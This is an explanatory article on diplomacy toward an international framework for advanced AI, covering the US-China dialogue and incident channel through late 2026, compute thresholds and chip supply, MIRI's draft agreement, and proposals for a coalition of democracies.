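# Negotiations between governments on a framework for advanced AI

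## The countries, the terms and the talks so far

Advanced AI, also called frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their immediate successors. A framework for advanced AI is an agreement between governments, legally binding or not, that sets aims, duties and procedures for these systems. No such framework covers the United States and China, the two countries with the strongest AI programs. By early December 2026 they had an official dialogue on AI, a promise to open an incident channel (a direct line for warning each other of serious AI accidents or attacks), and a spoken understanding that humans should take part in military decisions.

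People who want a framework disagree about who should negotiate it. Some would start with the United States and China, some with a group of democracies, and some with as many countries as are willing to join. Others oppose any binding limits. All of them draw on the same short diplomatic record, which begins in November 2023, and few facts about who has the models and chips.

### Terms and units

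"Superintelligence" now has two meanings. Researchers use it for AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Since September 2026 the White House has also used "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general. President Trump prefers it because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*. In American documents from that month on, an "SI incident" is any AI incident, even one involving an ordinary chatbot.

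Negotiators who want a numerical threshold usually base it on computing power. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total number of FLOP in a training run (the long computation that produces a model) measures its size. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a developer must report a run, get approval for it, or not start it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

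Stocks of chips are measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. One H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format common in training. At full speed, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would therefore take 10²⁶ ÷ (10⁵ × 10¹⁵) = 10⁶ seconds, or about twelve days, to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Real clusters reach perhaps a third to a half of full speed, so three to five weeks is more realistic. Chips interest people who draft agreements because the calculation also works in reverse. Anyone who knows how many chips a country can use, and for how long, can calculate the maximum size of any training run it could have carried out.

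Verification is how one party checks that another keeps its promises. A confidence-building measure, such as giving notice or exchanging data, lowers suspicion without limiting what a state may do. The planned US-China incident channel is one such measure. The two countries' 2024 statement on nuclear weapons goes further by limiting conduct, but they have no agreed way to verify it.

### Who leads, and by how much

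American companies, above all Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest publicly available models as of late 2026. The best Chinese models trail them by some months. Chinese developers release many of their models as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Comparing public models may misstate the gap between the two countries, because laboratories keep some systems unreleased and outsiders cannot easily rank those. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in the spring of 2026 to keep hackers from exploiting it, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

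The gap in chips looks wider. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads US relations with China, said on 20 November that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports him saying that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence. Chinese firms had ordered few of them, which Bessent attributed to their effort to build a domestic supply. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but does arithmetic at about the same speed, so it counts as roughly one H100-equivalent. A chip from Nvidia's next generation counts as two to three, so a Chinese buyer needs two to three times as many chips for the same arithmetic, plus the electricity and networking to run them. Bessent was defending his government's export policy on television,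 and "many years" is a loose phrase, but the licence rule is a matter of fact.

The models can be months apart while the chips are years apart partly because companies can use chips they don't own. Chinese firms rent computing power in data centres abroad, a practice the US Commerce Department moved to restrict in mid-November. Developers also find ways to train with less computing power, and some learn from their rivals' systems, with or without permission. TAG24 noted that the White House had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology. Nobody has published a breakdown of how much each factor contributes.

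The size of the gap between American and Chinese models matters for diplomacy. If it is a few months, the United States would soon lose its lead by holding back while China did not. If it is a year or more, the United States has room to slow down without falling behind, but it may not want to bargain away its lead.

Other countries have parts of the AI industry but no program on the same scale. Google DeepMind is based in London, and the French company Mistral trains its own models. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips using lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, and South Korean firms make much of the memory. An agreement between only the United States and China would exclude these governments, although several of them control something both countries need.

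### The forms an agreement can take

The word "agreement" covers several kinds of commitment, and they differ in who must approve them and how easily a successor can walk away.

- In a *joint statement*, two or more governments publish one text that they have negotiated together. It normally creates political commitments and no legal ones, so leaders can issue it on the day they meet, and a later leader can drop it without breaking the law.
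- An *executive agreement* is an American category. The president concludes it without the two-thirds Senate vote that the Constitution requires for treaties, on the strength of presidential powers, an existing statute or an earlier treaty. It can bind the United States under international law, but a later president can often end it alone.
- A *treaty*, in American usage, is an agreement that has passed that Senate vote. International lawyers use the word more broadly, for written agreements between states that international law governs, whatever their title. In China the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties.
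- A *framework convention* is a treaty of general duties. The parties later negotiate separate treaties, called protocols, that add specific limits. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer contained no schedule for cutting any chemical; the 1987 Montreal Protocol supplied one.

The readout, each government's own account of what the leaders agreed, ranks below all of these. The US-China record on AI consists of readouts and remarks by officials. Both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI safety that more than two dozen countries issued in Britain in November 2023, but they have published no joint text on AI of their own. Small differences between the American and Chinese readouts therefore deserve attention, because there is no agreed text to settle them.

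Official talks, which diplomats call Track 1, take place between people who speak for their governments. Unofficial talks, or Track 2, bring together scientists, scholars and former officials, who can discuss a technical safeguard or an embarrassing weakness without anyone treating the discussion as a concession. They cannot bind a government, so their ideas take effect only if they persuade officials at home. All the meetings described below are Track 1.

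### From Geneva to Lima, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to begin government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. In its summary, the White House mentioned addressing the risks of advanced AI systems. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2023) judged the agreement a modest result because nobody had made clear what form the talks would take or what they would cover.

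The United States and China held only one round of talks on AI before Biden left office, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the US National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department met a delegation led by Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America. The two sides issued separate summaries. The Americans reported an exchange on AI safety and said they had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on their AI industry and called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. Both governments described the discussion as constructive, but each summary included a complaint that the other left out.

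In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American and Chinese accounts matched on this point, and both added that the two countries should develop military AI prudently. The pledge covers only that decision and leaves open how far AI may process radar warnings, rank targets or draft the options a president sees in the last few minutes beforehand. It is still the clearest commitment on AI that the two governments have made, and the one on which their written accounts agree most closely.

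Little further cooperation followed until 2026, as TAG24 noted.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. During the trip, Bessent told CNBC that the two "AI superpowers" would start talking and set up a "protocol", mainly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. By "protocol" he meant a procedure, and nothing in his remarks suggested a treaty.

The formal announcement came from China on 19 May, when Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The South China Morning Post (2026) described the dialogue as a formal one on improving the governance of AI. Washington published no matching announcement. The White House's account of the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals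 with China* (2026), opened with a shared wish for "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" and presented the visit as a success for American workers, farmers and industry.

After Beijing, the American account of the dialogue was a cabinet member's television interview, and the Chinese account was a spokesman's answer at a press briefing. The two accounts also gave the dialogue different purposes. Bessent talked about the security problem of dangerous models in the hands of criminals or terrorists. Guo talked about promoting AI's development as well as its governance, for the benefit of "the international community". A dialogue can cover both, but an American official who wants to discuss stolen models and a Chinese official who wants to discuss access to technology are unlikely to write the same agenda.

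Specialists assessed the summit differently. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited it with moving AI into a more pragmatic setting and called the long-term prospects promising. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a Stanford University forum, found uncertain promise in the new channels. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that neither government's readout explicitly mentioned the wider contest over technology, which CSIS considered one of the forces that most shape the relationship. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested, as TAG24 also reported, that the AI talks might have a better atmosphere if the two sides discussed disputes such as chip exports in separate meetings.

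### Washington, September 2026

The United States and China placed their AI talks inside their trade negotiations. Their economic teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, just before and as Xi arrived for a state visit. They held a first session on AI under that trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which quoted the Chinese Commerce Ministry. The ministry later named Bessent as leader of the dialogue for the United States and Vice Premier He Lifeng as leader for China. Both also run the trade talks. The ministry described the consensus on AI as one of the outcomes of that round, in a statement reported in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

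The arrangement differs from the one in Geneva, where security and foreign-policy officials led the talks. Bessent and He have direct access to their presidents and a working relationship with each other, advantages that not every delegation had in 2024. But because they also lead the talks on tariffs and farm purchases, the AI talks can stall when those do, and either side might be tempted to give up a safety measure in exchange for a commercial concession.

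Each government then published its own list of results. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September. The Chinese government released its version on Saturday, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reproduced it. AI is the seventh of the eight items. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) set the two passages on AI next to each other, and they differ slightly.

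| | American fact sheet | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | the two countries "established" it | the two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | agreed to establish one "for SI incidents" | agree to establish one "for AI incidents" |

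The two columns are nearly the same in substance, which is an improvement on May, when only one government had put the dialogue in writing. The governments still differ over the name. The White House stated that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese list mentions no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout. The difference has no practical effect while both sides know that they mean AI in general. It would matter in a binding text, because a lawyer could later argue that "SI incidents" has the narrow sense researchers use. Under that reading, the duty to warn would cover almost nothing that happens today.

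The Chinese list also records that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The memorandum is separate from the AI incident channel, and neither published list links the two.

The presidents framed the results differently in public. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the White House, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Three days after the visit, Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global governance and repeated that the United Nations should have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The Chinese delegation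 had taken the same position in Geneva. The American account of the September summit contains nothing comparable on AI.

Bessent gave the fullest indication of what the Americans want to discuss. According to Yeni Şafak, his possible topics included how to respond to autonomous AI agents that nobody can control and how to stop cyber and biological weapons capabilities from spreading to non-state actors.

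### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Going beyond the September texts, he said the United States expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported these remarks and his warning that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

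The passage on testing is the most specific item on the American agenda, and the only one that would draw on the technical work of AI laboratories and government evaluators. It reflects one government's expectation, and neither the September list nor the Chinese account of the next summit includes pre-release testing. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Bessent said that the two countries were establishing the incident channel, which suggests that the work was still in progress.

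Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. They talked for about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that they agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship. On AI, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that, in the Chinese account, both sides also pledged to cooperate more on AI.

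As in May, the American account of the AI result came from Bessent on CNBC. On 20 November he described two rules that the presidents had accepted. Humans should "always be involved" when SI makes a military decision of any kind, and SI should take no major military action on its own. The first rule would cover even a drone's choice of flight path or a computer's sorting of spare parts, while the second would allow a great deal of autonomy in smaller actions. Later in the interview he spoke of "no major military operation" starting without a human, so the second rule seems the likelier meaning, though no published text confirms it.

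The understanding is broader than the one reached in Lima, because it covers more than nuclear weapons, but it is also weaker. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks. Xi's reported words are consistent with it, but he spoke about AI in general and did not mention the military. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed at the end of November that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The word "involved" is also vague. It could describe an officer who presses a button to approve a machine's list of targets or one who spends an hour checking the list. In an interview with VOA, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council worried that without clear limits on which decisions stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come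 to rely on the machine's recommendation.

Trump's other statements that week are hard to reconcile. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* relayed a Fox News report in which he said that he and Xi both wanted regulations. But he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI in his remarks to the Shenzhen summit, and Euronews headlined its report *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He may accept bilateral rules and refuse global ones, but he has not spelled out that distinction.

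### Whether the November round took place

Whether the deadline was met depends on what counts as a round. The Korea Times took the fact sheet's "next exchange" to mean the Trump-Xi meeting in Shenzhen. On that reading, the presidents met the deadline themselves, in a conversation that also covered trade, Taiwan and drug enforcement. The Chinese Commerce Ministry seemed to interpret it differently, since it described the first session as part of the dialogue under Bessent and He and expected the next before the end of November.

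No public report of a second session under those two men had appeared by early December. They may still have held one, since the first session became public only when a ministry spokesman mentioned it at a press conference afterwards, and Bessent was in Shenzhen with the president. But Ng reported that the same ministry announced on 19 November that the new US-China Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video six days earlier. If the AI dialogue had also met formally that month, the ministry would have had good reason to announce it too. The safest reading is that the leaders discussed AI in November and that the dialogue itself has had one confirmed session, in September.

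Trump and Xi plan to hold their fourth meeting of the year in mid-December, at the summit of the Group of 20 large economies, which the United States will host at Doral, near Miami. The unresolved issues AsiaOne listed for that meeting are both about trade. They are a reciprocal tariff cut and the future of a tariff truce that, according to Ng, runs until 10 January 2027. AI may come up again, and the action plan promised in Shenzhen could put it on the agenda, but neither government has announced an AI result for the meeting.

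### What remains undefined

Both governments have committed to an incident channel, but neither has published any of the details someone would need to use it. If an AI agent run by an American company broke into a Chinese hospital's network on a Saturday night, several things about how to use the channel would be unclear.

First, neither the fact sheet nor the Chinese list identifies who would answer the phone. Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but a finance minister's office and a vice premier's staff are unlikely to keep a round-the-clock watch. The planned military memorandum would presumably create a separate line between the armed forces, and nobody has said which line would carry news of an AI attack on a military network.

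It is just as unclear whether the break-in would count. The September texts refer to "incidents", while Bessent spoke in November of serious ones. Mint described the channel's purpose as giving notice of threats related to the technology, which could include dangers that have not yet caused harm. The morning after the announcement, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear what kind of incident would justify using the channel. The published wording also leaves open whether a government must report what a private company's system has done, and the strongest American models all belong to private companies.

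Berkowitz added that it was also unclear what kinds of notification each side would give. A useful message about the hospital might need to include the name of the model, the method of the intrusion and a way to shut the agent down. An American official would hesitate to share the first two, which could help China's own hackers, and might not have the third. Neither government has said how quickly it would have to send a warning, whether the other side could pass the information on, or what would happen if one of them learned of an incident and kept quiet.

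## The case for the United States and China negotiating first

People who want the United States and China to negotiate first usually argue that American and Chinese developers do most of the work on advanced AI, and that neither government will hold back while the other carries on. They also argue that two governments can agree on a text, and later amend it, faster than twenty can, and that once the two governments have agreed, they can offer and withhold enough to get most other countries to join them.

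### How much time each country's agreement buys

Few people dispute that most advanced AI development happens in the United States and China. Stanford University's AI Index counted 50 notable American models in 2025 and 30 Chinese ones, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Private investment in AI is about 23 times larger in the United States, but the leading Chinese models perform nearly as well as their American rivals on benchmarks. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that the gap in scores shrank from 15 percent early in the year to about 3 percent after a September release by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. These percentages don't translate neatly into months, but they make it hard to treat China's agreement as a formality.

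American officials openly refuse to slow down alone. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026). David Sacks, who advises him on AI, said in September that China had already rejected a slower pace and that the United States could neither trust it nor verify its promises (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). Sacks was arguing against any deal. Supporters of starting with the two countries conclude instead that if each government races because it fears the other, only a commitment that covers both can remove that reason to race.

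Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated how much time such a commitment would gain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence. They wrote that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a US-China agreement that nobody enforced elsewhere would last until the next closest developer caught up, "likely in a couple of years".

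By these estimates, China is the best first partner for the United States. A pause gains time only until the closest developer outside it catches up. If the United States, Britain, France, Japan and every other democracy paused together, the closest outsider would still be a Chinese company, and the pause would still gain about six months. If China joined, the closest outsider would be perhaps two years behind. China's participation would therefore add about eighteen months, and no other single country's would add any time until China had joined.

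The estimates are rough. They appear in a single sentence, rely on a public comparison of models from 2025, and assume that the outsiders keep advancing at their present speed. If the gap with China has narrowed since then, China would catch up in less than six months during an American pause. Stricter export controls might lengthen that time. The estimates also cover only the time a rival needs to reach today's frontier. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

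### A council of two

MIRI's draft agreement puts an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first two members. The council sets policy, adopts the budget, approves inspections at short notice and appoints the head of a technical body for a four-year term, renewable once. Every new decision needs the consent of all council members, and any member can veto the technical body's actions. Scher and colleagues chose this design because an agreement is easier to adjust when fewer governments have to approve each change.

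The draft allows for adjustments because AI methods change quickly. If researchers found a way to train a dangerous model with far less computing power than the draft allows, the head of the technical body could lower the limit without waiting for the council. The old limit would return after thirty days if either Washington or Beijing refused to confirm the change.

Keeping the council small makes unanimous agreement more likely, up to a point. If each member independently has a 90 percent chance of accepting a proposed change, two members will both accept it 81 percent of the time (0.9²), while ten will all accept it only about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). But rivals are harder to satisfy than friends, and if the United States and China each independently had a 60 percent chance of accepting a change, both would accept it 36 percent of the time, barely more often than the ten.

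The two governments have made one clear commitment on AI, their 2024 statement on human control of nuclear decisions. It took more than a year to negotiate, according to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, partly because talks with Washington on the subject risked exposing a difference between China and Russia. Authority over the issue is also scattered within both governments. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies with some part in it, from the Treasury to the National Security Agency, and finds that none is clearly in charge of it.

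Scher and colleagues expect the council to add states with great power or particular leverage over AI. The council can also invite others to its discussions and share sensitive information with them, but these guests would have no vote. The article that creates the council sets no test for admission, so the two founders would have to agree on each new member.

### What supporters want the two countries to do

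Starting with the United States and China has broader support than MIRI's plan. Many advocates of a two-country start want talks but no limits on AI.

On the Chinese side, Fudan University's commentary argues that the two countries owe the rest of the world a dialogue because they have the most intensive model research and the most critical computing resources. It adds that they share an interest in keeping terrorists and criminals away from powerful models. The World Internet Conference (2026), a Chinese-led organisation, published a similar case in April. It quoted researchers from Brookings, a Washington think tank, who expected that "neither side likely will gain a decisive edge" and that American and Chinese laboratories would advance in parallel. If neither country can expect to win outright, each gives up less by talking early. The organisation also quoted Donald Lewis of the Center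 for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, on the structural foundations for working together.

Chinese advocates generally see bilateral talks as a step toward wider international agreement. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in October that the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). A paper from Tsinghua CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposes that the two take their understanding on nuclear weapons to the other nuclear states. It says neither government is likely to endorse a formal "G2", meaning joint leadership by the two, but that they would set the agenda together in practice. Avoiding a formal G2 fits the Foreign Ministry's position that the United Nations should have the central role.

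American advocates tend to set narrower aims. In a Brookings commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend regular exchanges between technical experts on a short list of risks: cyberattacks, help with building weapons, and unreliable systems that could damage critical infrastructure. They don't want a treaty or shared norms. They adopt the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in which each country would share its methods for testing models and take its own precautions regardless of what the other does. In their view, the 2024 nuclear statement already worked this way, because each government had its own reasons for keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons and the diplomats negotiated only when and where to say so.

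Others want the two governments to go further and address the development of AI itself. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes for agreements that would constrain China's development of AI and, modestly, America's. MacCarthy and Schonander disagree with him. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, urged the two governments to discuss the speed of development. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes a treaty that would restrict development only if models came too close to being able to cause a global catastrophe.

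These plans depend on different parts of the four-step argument. A technical exchange works even if one country contributes more than the other, so it doesn't matter whether either would slow down alone. It also gives the two countries little to impose on anyone else. A treaty with limits works only if every step holds, and the objections below apply mostly to treaties.

### Rules that other countries did not write

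A deal between two governments could leave the other 190 or so with rules they had no part in writing. This complaint was already prominent in September, when 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union signed a call for control of frontier AI without the United States or China. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), a column in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, argued that a US-China channel may reduce miscalculation but "does nothing to verify, standardise or include". Vashistha (2026) likewise objected in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that the rest of the world has little say in how companies build and test AI.

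MIRI's draft agreement gives other countries reason to worry. In any member country, a training run above a fairly low monitoring threshold would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either could refuse. A French or Indian company with a medium-sized project would need permission from two foreign governments.

Scher and colleagues answer that most states would join once they understood the risks, and that the United States and China could offer security and access to AI computing, and use sanctions as a last resort. They concede that permanent members of the UN Security Council and other states with large economies and armies would join only if membership served their interests. The incentives would probably work on a country that buys all its chips abroad, but they look much weaker against France, which has nuclear weapons and its own AI developer.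 A seat on the agreement's council might persuade France, but each new seat would make the council slower.

The objection is much weaker for testing standards, because other governments can copy a standard without joining anything. Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which developers give the US government access to certain models before release. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), calls the scheme a template that other governments can adapt.

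The rivalry also limits what wider forums can achieve. *এআই ‘শাসনব্যবস্থায়’ ভূরাজনীতির টানাপোড়েন*, a column by a former UNESCO official in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, describes a new Chinese-led AI organisation of 38 countries and an American plan to press allies to choose a side. While the two powers recruit for rival groups, a forum that includes everyone is likely to split between them. An understanding between the two would make the wider talks easier, even for governments that resent being left out at first.

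### Trade and chips

The relationship between the two countries is a shaky foundation for any agreement, especially while their AI talks sit inside the trade negotiations.

MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls out of the AI talks, as would McGuire, although he wants tighter controls. A Fudan University commentary takes nearly the opposite view, calling chips the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity". The licences that Washington granted around the May summit show why. According to Fudan, about ten Chinese companies could each buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. The US government would take a share of the revenue, and the chips would pass through the United States for testing. Chinese officials worried about tampering, and buying on those terms could look like accepting American authority over China's supply.

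So far the two governments have kept talking despite their dispute over chips. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported that in November Bessent announced the understanding on military AI and said that the United States would keep restricting advanced chips.

Negotiators could leave chips out of a first round on testing or incidents, but an agreement to limit training would have to regulate them. Under MIRI's draft, sales of AI chips between members would normally be approved, while sales of chipmaking machines would need the council's consent. The United States would have to give up most of its current policy on selling chips to China, though it could still block sales of the machines. Critics in Congress would attack that concession, and Beijing would probably ask for it early.

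### A third country, or a company that moves

If the United States and China agreed to stop, developers elsewhere could catch up faster than their present resources suggest, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, if a model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train when the pause began, a developer could match it two years later with a ninth of that, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would complete that run in roughly four to six weeks at realistic speeds, and many governments and large companies could afford one.

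The calculation probably overstates the danger, because American and Chinese researchers make much of the progress in methods, and MIRI's draft would restrict their work as well. But a few good ideas from elsewhere could shorten the two years, and neither founder would control when they came.

Companies could also move abroad. Each government would promise to stop prohibited training within its own jurisdiction, but a laboratory might move its researchers to a country outside the agreement and rent computing power there, as some Chinese companies already rent it abroad to get around American controls. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models that, by mid-2025, had already used more training computation than their draft would allow. Developers have released many of these as open-weight models, which nobody can recall, so a company outside the agreement could keep improving them.

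Scher and colleagues address both worries by proposing controls on hardware. Training at this scale takes thousands of specialised chips, and members would normally refuse to sell those chips, or the equipment for making them, to countries outside the agreement. Those countries would keep the chips they already had, so the restriction would work better the earlier it began. It would also need the cooperation of several governments besides the two founders.

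### The countries that make the chips

Any government whose cooperation an agreement needs has a veto in practice, even if it has no vote. By that test, a few small and medium-sized countries matter more than much larger ones.

- Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors for AI, according to Scher and colleagues, and only two or three of its plants probably support the manufacturing process that most AI chips use.
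- The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on those chips.
- South Korea is home to SK Hynix and Samsung, two of the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. The third, Micron, is American.
- Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive coatings used in advanced lithography and most of the machines that apply them. Their refusal would take effect more slowly, as factories used up their stocks.

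MIRI's draft would halt production at any AI chip plant that inspectors could not monitor. Even if Washington and Beijing agreed to inspections, Taiwan would have to let inspectors into its chip plants, and South Korea would have to let them into its memory factories.

The United States has some power to press these governments. The Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, largely at American urging. But in the spring of 2026 a US House committee was still advancing a bill to align allied controls with American ones, as Fudan University noted, which suggests that persuasion had not been enough. China has less influence over the suppliers and is trying to depend on them less. Chinese companies made more than 41 percent of the AI accelerator chips shipped in China in 2025. As that share grows, the suppliers lose leverage over China but keep most of their leverage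 over other countries that might try to catch up.

Taiwan needs separate treatment because Beijing regards it as part of China and would not accept it as an equal party. Scher and colleagues point to Taiwan's position under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts the spread of nuclear weapons. Taiwan is not a party, but it has declared that it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar declaration on chips would avoid the question of Taiwan's status. Taiwan's government would still have to consent, and it might fear a bargain between Washington and Beijing at its expense.

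The suppliers don't need to be present at the start. An incident channel or an exchange of testing methods requires nothing from ASML or TSMC, and each additional delegation would slow the talks. Three of the four governments are also allied with the United States, two through bilateral defence treaties and the third through NATO. If they joined early, China would be negotiating with a group of American allies and might ask to bring partners of its own. Limits on training or the tracking of chips, however, could not succeed without the suppliers' consent, so the natural time for them to join is the second step, before anyone signs such limits.

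Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wants other countries included sooner. In an August essay quoted in Global Times' *Turbulent new era of AI calls for co-op rather than unilateralism*, he urged the countries that host leading developers and those that control critical parts of the supply chain to "begin meeting now", before competition makes cooperation harder. Separate consultations with these countries could address part of his concern without enlarging the US-China talks. They would have to begin early, because a two-country pause might gain only a couple of years, and Washington and Beijing took more than a year to agree on a single principle about nuclear weapons.

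## The case for democracies agreeing among themselves first

Most of the governments that could block a US-China deal over chips are democracies with close ties to the United States. Some advocates of a framework would therefore have the United States and its allies settle common rules for advanced AI first, and then approach China as a group.

Supporters of this approach expect allies to find it easier to check on one another, because allied governments already share intelligence and have courts that can punish a company for lying to an inspector. They also believe a group holding the best models and most of the chip supply could get better terms from Beijing than a government negotiating without a prior agreement. They argue that the founders would have to concede less because authoritarian governments would not help write the rules.

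### Amodei's position in 2026

The best-known version of this case comes from Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of the companies the rules would bind. The rules might also benefit Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company loses little if everyone slows down together, and keeping chips from China holds back some of its competitors.

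Amodei began the year with a warning about China. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted his January essay, which described China as the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI and added that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". In June, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed that independent testers examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that would speed up the other three. Governments could block a model that failed. Democracies would then form a coalition to apply these ideas across borders. Its members would

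- share chips and chipmaking machines freely and deny them to adversaries;
- adopt compatible safety rules, and have their police and intelligence services work together against misuse;
- spread the economic benefits, for instance by harmonising the approval of new medicines;
- defend one another with AI and against it, which includes producing drones and cyberdefences together;
- renounce AI-powered repression and accept safeguards for civil liberties;
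- coordinate economic policy if AI puts many people out of work.

Each state would keep full authority over its own affairs, and Amodei suggested no council or voting rule. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and admit other countries as they met its standards, "ideally" until the whole world had joined. If that failed, the coalition would be able to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that stayed repressive.

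The geopolitical part of the June essay mentions China once, as the target of export controls. Amodei proposed no talks with Beijing and no shared limits. China could in principle qualify for membership, but its government would first have to give up surveillance methods it relies on.

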